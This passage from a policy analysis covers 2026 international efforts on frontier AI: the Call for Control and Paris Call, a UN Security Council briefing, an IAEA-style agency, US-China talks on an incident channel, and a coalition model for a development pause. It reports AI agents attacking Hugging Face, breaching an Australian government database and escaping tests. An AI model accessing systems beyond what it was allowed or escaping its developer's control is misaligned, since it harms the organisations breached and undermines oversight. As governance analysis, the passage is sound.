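| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with enough access for evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate |
| Internal use of models | Not mentioned | Shutdown mechanisms must cover it |
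| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious ones | Signatories see value in better reporting |
| International body | UN members should explore one | Signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Capability thresholds | States should meet when models cross them, but the text names none | None |
| Access | Oversight should not widen the gap in AI's benefits | Test results should be easier for countries in different regions to obtain |
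| Pause | Not requested | Developers must be able to pause a model, with no condition that requires it |
| Legal force | None | None |

Both texts call for oversight, and neither would require developers to slow down. The September leaders asked for more, including an institution that could one day supervise a halt, but their demands fell mainly on companies and governments that had not signed, so the leaders themselves had little to give up. In November, the companies signed promises about their own products, which probably explains the qualifications on outside evaluation. The promise about shutdown mechanisms is more meaningful, though, because the companies that made it can carry it out.

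Neither text would have given Britain's testers access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. American organisations did test it, so Anthropic could have said it had allowed independent evaluation. The Call for Control requires qualified evaluators with sufficient access, and the Paris Call requires evaluation that fits existing arrangements, but neither gives a signatory government the right to send its own testers.

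## The Security Council meeting and the United Nations process

The United States and China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, but both have permanent seats on the UN Security Council. They had to state their positions on frontier AI at a Council meeting on 23 September 2026, two days after the Call for Control appeared. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

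### Why France convened the Council

France held the Council's monthly rotating presidency in September. The French government argued that advanced AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which they can use for peaceful or harmful purposes. On this view, AI is a matter of international peace and security, which the Council is responsible for. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

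The summer's incidents helped his case. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over the five days of the July attack, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics in June. The government had learned of the breach only in September.

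Britain had organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held a third in September 2025. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members already disagreed at that meeting about whether to centralise AI governance or leave it to national frameworks. The American position had changed more than the others. The Biden administration convened the 2024 meeting, but less than two years later the Trump administration was the main opponent of any result.

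### What the four speakers asked for

France invited one scientist and three chief executives to brief the ministers. The scientist, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for more than the executives did. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for compulsory liability insurance and for frontier AI to be licensed like medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy.

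Because developers would need this proof before training, the rule would also cover models that companies keep for internal use. The rule could amount to a halt, although Bengio did not use that word. He told the Council that the companies had "no convincing technical solutions" to the dangers of their products. If he is right, a strict licensing body would have to refuse the next generation of models until someone found a solution.

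Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the ministers, but he advised them not to count on the companies doing so.

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a similar standard without the outside judge. He said that companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share newly found vulnerabilities. Through these channels, a government without access to the strongest models could at least learn which of its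 systems those models can break into. Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed cooperation in three areas:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
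- systems of evaluation and verification, so that states can assess frontier models and check one another's commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a notification system for incidents that affect global security

They do not include limits on the speed of development, which Amodei had proposed in his essay eleven days earlier. He may have thought the Council could not agree on any.

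The fourth speaker, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked. According to Xinhua, he thought the greatest danger was the unequal spread of powerful AI, which can favour attackers over defenders and a few companies or countries over the rest. He suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and called for wider use of open-source AI. Openness also suits Hugging Face's business, because it hosts open models. Of the four speakers, he came closest to the complaints about access that governments had made in June.

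Delangue's remedy conflicts with Bengio's. A developer can hardly prove that a model will stay safe once anyone can download and alter it, so a strict licence would probably exclude the strongest open-weight models. Delangue also warned against basing decisions on fear and science-fiction imagery, while Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent".

All four agreed that companies should report incidents under shared rules, and Bengio and Altman added that states first need a common way to define or classify them. The Australian breach is a good argument for such rules, since a government should not need three months to find out that someone else's AI agent has accessed its database.

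### What the member states said

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had already said in New Delhi in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

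Kratsios offered access instead of governance, saying that Washington wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had made the same offer at greater length on 25 June, at a summit of the Pax Silica group. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he urged governments to seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, through partnerships between free-market economies rather than rebuild whole supply chains at home. The order against Anthropic was still in force when he spoke, so allies had reason to wonder how secure their share of the benefits would be.

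France came closest to asking for a slower pace. Barrot said that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control them, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese report that covers the positions of all five permanent members. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism to govern AI. His principle would require a slowdown if capabilities are already ahead of people's ability to control them, but the report does not mention him saying that they are.

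China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. He spent much of his speech on access, saying that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He objected to exclusive "small circles" and to forcing countries to take sides, presumably a criticism of American chip controls and Pax Silica. He also called for better regulation, emergency responses and cross-border cooperation, with the UN as the main channel.

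China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's attitude. But China gives up little by supporting UN oversight as long as the United States rejects it, and this support does not show what Chinese developers would let an inspector see.

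Russia's deputy representative agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said that each state should set its own controls and that any talks should be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments. Consensus would let any participant block a decision, and purely intergovernmental talks would give companies and scientists no formal role in making one. Russia and the United States therefore both oppose an international authority over AI, with Russia citing national control and the United States citing innovation.

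Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments must make AI companies transparent and get better at preventing accidents, and that the great benefits of AI depend on regulation. The demand for transparency was natural, since the British government's testers had just been left out of the checks on Mythos 5.1. Miliband also said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards.

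Pakistan is one of the Council's ten elected members, which have no veto. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke at the briefing, according to Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026). Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reported that he called for human control over AI, warned against excluding countries from the technology and backed a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation. He also did not want AI to become "another facet of ongoing arms race", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026).

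Liberia's representative, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, made the broadest claim for the Council's authority. He said that any technology that affects war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He wanted members to organise a common defence before a collapse, but he warned against regulating too much as well as too little. Three other elected members, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had signed the Call for Control two days earlier.

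| Member | Pace of development | Who should set the rules | Other demands or offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No pause | No global authority | Allies and partners share in the benefits |
| France | In step with the ability to control AI | States together, within the UN | A global governance mechanism |
| China | Development and security in balance | The UN as main channel | Free choice of technology, open source, a greater voice for developing countries |
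| Russia | No position reported | Each state for itself | Talks between governments, by consensus |
| Britain | No position reported | Governments, with global standards through the G20 | Transparent companies, prevention of accidents |
| Pakistan | No arms race | UN dialogue and a Chinese-led initiative | Human control, no exclusion from technology |
| Liberia | No position reported | The Council has a role | Common defences before a crisis, neither too much regulation nor too little |

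Kratsios rejected a pause that none of these governments is reported to have requested. He may have been responding more to the American executives in the room than to the ministers.

### What each UN body can do

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every state. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The two countries with the leading developers are both permanent members, so either could veto any resolution that would limit frontier AI. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the United States could not have used it to keep France from holding the meeting.

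The Council can act fast when its five permanent members agree. It adopted resolution 1373, which requires all states to suppress the financing of terrorism, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004 it adopted resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Amodei's ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could follow that model, because no permanent member wants terrorists to have them. The ban would restrict what people do with models but would not limit how fast companies build them.

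The September meeting was a briefing, so it ended without a vote. The earlier meetings did not lead to binding rules on AI either. At the end of 2025, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which commits only those four, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Language about new technology was also one reason for reportedly tense talks over a Council statement on terrorism in September 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

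The Council discussed technology again on 24 November, this time in a debate on resolving conflicts that focused mainly on war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", Global Issues reported. Fu again complained about technological barriers and governments that define national security too broadly, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

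Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the second, on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. In August 2025 the Assembly created two new bodies, both limited to non-military AI.

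One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel assesses evidence for governments but is not supposed to prescribe policy, so Bengio was presumably speaking for himself when he called for licences. Shortly before the Council met, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which gave governments without their own testers an account from a source other than OpenAI or the US government. But the panel cannot compel a company to hand over data or a model, so it knows little about models that companies do not share.

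The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. In September, Pakistan welcomed the first meeting. The Dialogue's chairs summarise the discussion, but the participants cannot adopt rules. Its main value so far is giving countries outside the G7 and the Security Council a regular place to talk about AI.

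More governments now raise AI at the UN. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate that September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of the global discussion but was still part of it.

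### The atomic agency as a model

The leaders behind the Call for Control want UN members to explore a new institution, and CeSIA, the French AI safety group, wants one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI also wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The IAEA does several jobs, and some would be much easier to copy than others.

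Accident reporting is probably the easiest measure to agree on. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states took only five months to negotiate a convention, under the IAEA, that obliges them to give early warning of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. An AI convention would need an agreed definition of an incident, which is why Bengio asked for one. It would also be harder to enforce. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms at a Swedish power plant before the Soviet government admitted the accident, but a model that escapes inside a company's own network may leave no sign that other countries can detect.

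The IAEA's safety standards are mostly advisory, and national regulators adopt them because they are useful. Government testers could likewise adopt common standards for evaluating AI models, without any state giving up authority.

Inspection is much harder. IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material, using a figure of eight kilograms of plutonium for one bomb. Inspectors could count AI chips similarly, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes in its draft treaty. But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling as training methods improve, and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything. To learn what a model can do, inspectors would also need evaluator access to the model itself, which is a company's most valuable secret.

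The nuclear system is also a poor precedent because its inspection rules are loosest for the nuclear powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the Council's permanent members, only volunteer certain sites. An AI agency built on that principle would inspect Brazil and Norway thoroughly, but the United States and China would choose which of their sites to open. To be useful, it would have to apply the stricter rules to the United States and China instead.

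The treaty also promises states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection a share in peaceful nuclear technology, which the IAEA helps them to use. A similar exchange of oversight for access to advanced AI might attract the countries that complained in June, as well as Pakistan. It would be difficult to arrange, because a model that can find security flaws in a hospital's network can be used either to fix them or to exploit them, whereas a power reactor is not itself a weapon. An agency could more safely offer test results, computing time or models with strong safeguards. To offer the best models, it would still need the consent of American companies and probably of the US government.

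Enforcement is the part of the IAEA model that would work least well for AI. The IAEA cannot punish violations itself and reports them to the Security Council. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006, but in March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored them. In a dispute over frontier AI, the accused state would most likely be the United States or China, either of which could veto any penalty. An AI agency could still publish its findings, which might be useful.

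The time needed to set up an institution is a further difficulty. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. AI models' time horizons would double twelve times in that time at the rate METR measured. A new institution would have to start with a small part of the task, such as incident reports, while governments argued about the rest.

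### Who objects to a new institution

The United States objects to the whole idea of an international agency supervising AI companies. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". Washington also objects because most of the companies under supervision would be American, so foreign officials would gain a say over American products and perhaps see American secrets.

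This objection is strongest against inspection and licensing but weak against an incident register, which doesn't have to reveal how a model works and would have helped Australia, an American ally.

Russia would accept talks but not decisions above the national level. China supports a UN framework but has also promoted its own organisation, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. It is the first intergovernmental body devoted to AI, and Fu invited more countries to join in his September speech. States can evidently found an AI institution without the United States, but such an institution would have no authority over American developers, and a US ally that joined could lose its place in Pax Silica if the State Department sends its draft letter.

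Britain's G20 route avoids the argument over a new institution. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States could block a British text there too, but the group is smaller and can agree on testing standards without a charter or inspectors. Without inspectors, however, it could not check whether anyone followed the standards.

American officials are less hostile to incident reports when only one other government is involved. Before Xi's visit to Washington that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had discussed, without the UN, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

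## The talks between the United States and China

The alert system that Bessent described became part of an agreement that same week. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not commit to slowing development. By American accounts, they also agreed on some principles about safety and military use.

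### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

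In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI again. The two sides had little trust in each other. In a memo, Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The talks planned for September would be the first devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office, as Chen reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026).

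Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the two countries' "first dialogue" on the subject, apparently not counting Geneva, and said it was part of the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

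This arrangement gives AI a regular place on the agenda of senior officials who meet often. It also ties the talks to tariffs and soybeans, so a trade dispute could interrupt them. And neither Bessent nor He runs an agency that tests models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with a role in governing frontier AI, none of which is clearly responsible for evaluating models or reducing risks with China. It describes a similar problem in Beijing.

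Trump played down the Washington meeting in advance, saying on the morning of 24 September that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that this was "China's position also", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both accounts of China's position can be accurate, since a government can want better safeguards without wanting developers to slow down.

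### What the two governments say they settled

The White House released a fact sheet on the Washington meeting late on Friday 25 September, and Xinhua published China's list of eight outcomes the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two accounts agree on the substance: a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel for incidents.

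The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are limited to systems far beyond human ability. The difference in names is harmless, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

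Claims about the Shenzhen meeting also call for caution, because the firmest ones come from American interviews. After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headline calls this an agreement, but the leaders shared only the opinion that guardrails are good and had not yet agreed on any. The same day, Trump said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation that would "control and suppress" the technology.

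Bessent announced the military understanding on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first statement would cover even a drone choosing a single target. Under the second, a commander could approve an attack and let AI choose the targets. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

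China's account of the Shenzhen talks supports the general idea. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should increase contacts and coordination, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. His remarks are compatible with both of Bessent's versions but don't commit China to either.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks agreed in Washington | Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits | AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
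| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Safety, at Shenzhen | Trump: "at least minimum guardrails", undefined | Xi: prevent risks from AI |
| Human control, at Shenzhen | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | Xi: AI always under human control |

The military understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Even the nuclear issue is difficult, because a human who gives the final order may still rely on an AI system for warning of incoming missiles. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two governments to find red lines that both can accept.

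### Whether the dialogue has met

Officials have met at least once under the dialogue, if the New York talks count. Both governments appear to count them, because each called the November session the "next" exchange. In that case, the leaders formally established the dialogue a few days after officials had begun it.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI nine days later, but their conversation was not a substitute for a meeting of testers to compare methods.

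The incident channel was at a similar stage. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, which does not mean it was working.

### How an incident channel works

An incident channel is a line of communication between two governments, with an understanding about when to use it. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the purpose as letting either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. In practice, that would probably take four steps:

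1. A developer finds that a model has escaped from a test or broken into an outside system.
2. The developer tells its own government.
3. That government decides that the incident is serious enough and sends an alert, ideally saying what the model did, which systems it may have reached and how to recognise it.
4. The other government checks its networks, asks questions and holds back from retaliating until it has answers.

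The last step is the main reason to have a channel. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for five days in July. If they had attacked a Chinese bank instead, investigators would have traced the intrusion to American computers and might reasonably have blamed the US government. A prompt warning through the channel could prevent that mistake.

An alert between governments can fail at each step. A government may not learn of an incident in time to warn others; Australia learned of OpenAI's June breach three months late. A government that does know has a reason to stay silent, because an alert reveals to a rival what a model can do and how badly its developer controls it. The government that receives the alert may not believe it, because a state that had attacked deliberately could blame a rogue model. It may also refuse to take the call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a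 call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what a definition could look like. The two countries promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. An AI agreement could likewise name events such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control or an agent entering another country's critical infrastructure.

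Berkowitz wrote that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963 without giving up any missiles, and they agreed on the first limits on their long-range missiles only in 1972. Similarly, both countries could keep every promise about the new channel and still double their spending on new AI models. An incident channel is used after something has gone wrong, whereas a limit on development is meant to stop companies from building the dangerous system.

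The channel could still make a pause easier to agree on. The two governments could use it to share evidence of AIs going rogue, and a series of frightening alerts might persuade leaders who ignore scientists. But the governments would also need a way to verify a pause, which the channel does not provide.

### Washington's lead and the new chip restrictions

American officials see a Chinese lead in AI as worse than the risks of developing it quickly. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). If he is right, Washington should refuse any pause that gives China time to catch up, however dangerous AI may be.

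After Shenzhen, Bessent gave a further reason, saying that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that an American technological lead was the best defence. By this argument, the United States could never safely stop, because Chinese developers will always have another model on the way. The argument also holds only if the stronger American models stay under control, which the summer's incidents put in doubt.

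The second American interest is economic growth. American companies sell most of the world's frontier AI, so they would lose the most sales in a pause. The administration also wants to sell chips to China, though its members disagree about how many. Bessent spoke of differences between the Treasury and Lutnick's Commerce Department over chip restrictions, then played them down in November.

The third obstacle is distrust. Washington believes Chinese companies steal models on an industrial scale, so it will not accept an unverified promise to stop training them. But it also dislikes verification, which would bring foreign inspectors into American data centres as well. Kratsios said of the new dialogue that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control".

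The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures further limit China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Renting lets a company in Shanghai train a model without importing chips. Bessent said afterwards that "remote access has been curtailed". Trump and Xi left the dispute over chips and export controls open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

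The restrictions make a pause more attractive to Beijing by worsening its shortage of chips. But they also make an American offer to pause less believable, since Beijing could suspect Washington of trying to preserve its lead.

### What Beijing wants

China's most obvious interest is computing power. The best Nvidia chip it can buy under American licences is the H200, a second-tier chip, but it has ordered few. Bessent says this is because China wants to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind".

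China's few orders for H200 chips weaken the argument in *AI 2027* that a chip shortage drives China towards a treaty. A government that short of chips would buy every H200 it could get. The low orders suggest that Beijing either expects a longer race, which would give it less reason to ask for a halt now, or fears dependence on American suppliers more than a temporary shortage. However, the account of these orders comes from Bessent, who has an interest in presenting the export controls as harmless to American sales.

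Beijing also objects to the controls on principle. After the Washington visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was speaking about the whole relationship, but "unilateral absolute advantage" describes fairly well what Washington wants from its chip restrictions.

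The Communist Party wants to keep control at home, which gives it a separate reason to worry about AI. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow the state's limits on content, and to pass a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. A model that its developer cannot control would be at least as unwelcome in Beijing as in Washington. But the party can restrain Chinese companies without a treaty, so it needs one only to restrain American companies.

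### China's proposals for global rules

China has proposed international institutions and principles for AI, but none of them limits how capable models may become. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their level of risk, and it opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers. At the Security Council, China again asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

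The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025, is the most concrete of these proposals. It is mainly meant to help developing countries share in AI and to align national rules and technical standards. It could become useful for safety if its members adopted common tests, but for now it is better suited to spreading AI than to restraining it. It also gives China influence over standards in countries where Chinese companies want customers.

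Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their domestic AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, following editions in 2024 and 2025. Zhang reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026) that it has an updated classification of risks and recommendations for technical countermeasures and governance. Recommendations do not stop a company from training a larger model, but the classification could help the incident channel. American officials could compare it with their own categories and look for events that both governments consider serious.

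Tsinghua CISS observed that Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda for its renewed dialogue with Washington and had let the United States shape many of the proposed topics. That is surprising for a government that wants to lead on global AI rules. Beijing may prefer to keep its demands private, or value the dialogue mainly as a sign that Washington treats it as an equal.

### Whether China would accept a pause

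One common reading of China's position is that the country would accept a pause because, as the trailing power, it would gain from one. The other is that Beijing talks about cooperation while its companies catch up.

The first reading depends on where the limit lies. Suppose developers everywhere had to stop at the level of today's best American models. Chinese developers could keep going until they reached that level, so their lag would shrink by the length of the pause, or disappear if the pause lasted at least as long as the lag. A six-month pause would halve a one-year lag and eliminate a six-month one. This assumes Chinese developers keep their present speed, though they might slow down without new American models to learn from.

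A lower limit that also stopped Chinese developers would keep the gap from growing and give China's chip industry time, but it would not let those developers catch up. Either kind of pause would be better for China than a race in which it fell further behind. China would gain less from a pause if it expected to overtake the Americans anyway.

China could be interested in a pause and still be unwilling to accept one. Inspectors would have to count its chips and might find the smuggled ones. They would also enter data centres that serve the Chinese state, possibly including its army. China would also have to trust that American companies had stopped, even though they can use a model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it.

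The evidence to date fits the second reading somewhat better. Chinese officials speak of human control and United Nations oversight, which has so far required little sacrifice from them. When reporters asked in September about a slower pace, the foreign ministry neither accepted nor refused it. China also promotes open-source AI abroad, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a government preparing to halt dangerous capabilities would have reason to be more careful. The American accusations of theft also support this reading, though China denies them.

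Trump said that China also wanted to leave AI as it was. That would be strong evidence against the first reading if Beijing had said the same, but Trump had his own reasons for claiming that nobody wanted new rules. His administration has also never offered China a pause, so Beijing has not had to decide whether to accept one. A government that wanted a pause might keep quiet about it, because asking would reveal that it expected to lose.

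Some future actions would help to tell the two readings apart:

| Subject | If China would accept a pause | If China is mainly catching up | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Beijing proposes one that binds its own developers | Beijing stays with principles | Principles only |
| Inspection | It offers access to Chinese data centres on equal terms | It supports oversight without details | General support for a UN framework |
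| Chip controls | It would accept a halt while they remain | It wants them lifted before any talk of limits | It objects to the controls, but nobody has offered a halt |
| Incidents | It reports serious Chinese ones without prompting | It mostly receives alerts | No agreed definition made public |
| A smaller gap | It still wants limits after drawing level | Its interest fades | China is still behind |

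An offer to allow inspections would be the strongest evidence that China sincerely wants a pause, because inspectors would see secrets Beijing would rather keep. A refusal would prove less, since a government can want a pause and still fear what inspectors would find. The demand about chips is also ambiguous, because China could sincerely want a pause in training and still need chips to run existing models for its hospitals and factories.

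Both readings may also be true, but at different times. Beijing can help its companies catch up now and ask for a limit later, either because China has caught up and wants to avoid an expensive race or because it has concluded that it will lose. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If Beijing wants limits on AI, it could propose them through that plan without publicly asking for a pause.

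## Which states would join a pause, and why

A pause would work only if China and the United States accepted it, but other states could help to start or enforce one. *AI 2027* predicts that European governments will demand a pause, as will China, India, Israel and Russia. What governments signed and refused to sign in 2026 is some evidence of which states would join.

### A simple model of joining

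In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce, which states therefore obey only when it is in their interest. He concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries are involved.

In a simplified version of the model, each state that restrains its AI developers loses *c* and gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b* in lower risk. If *m* states restrain their developers, each of them gains *m* × *b* − *c*, while an outsider gains the full *m* × *b*. The smallest coalition worth keeping has *k* members, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which *k* × *b* is at least *c*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 10, *k* is 4.

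| States that restrain | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| All 20 | 50 | No outsiders |

If one of the four left, the other three would each lose 1 and would give up too. The state that left would then get nothing instead of 2, so it stays. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 outside and would get only 5 inside. Economists call these two conditions internal and external stability, as *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains. If there were 20 such states, all of them would be much better off if they all restrained, but the treaty would still stop growing at four.

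States differ greatly in how much they would lose by restraining AI development and how much their restraint would reduce the risk. Suppose the United States and China would each lose 10, and each one's restraint would give every state, itself included, a benefit of 6 from lower risk. A state with no frontier developer would lose 0.05 and give every state 0.1. Such a state gains from restraint whatever others do, so twenty of them might all sign, but together they would give each state a benefit of only 2. Whether or not they sign, the United States would lose 10 and get back 6 if it stopped alone, so it would gain only if China stopped too.

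These numbers are invented, but they fit the Call for Control fairly well. Twenty countries signed at its launch, nearly all of them without a leading developer, and the United States and China did not sign. The model also helps explain why companies signed the Paris Call, since many of its promises required them to give up little.

### Where the model fails

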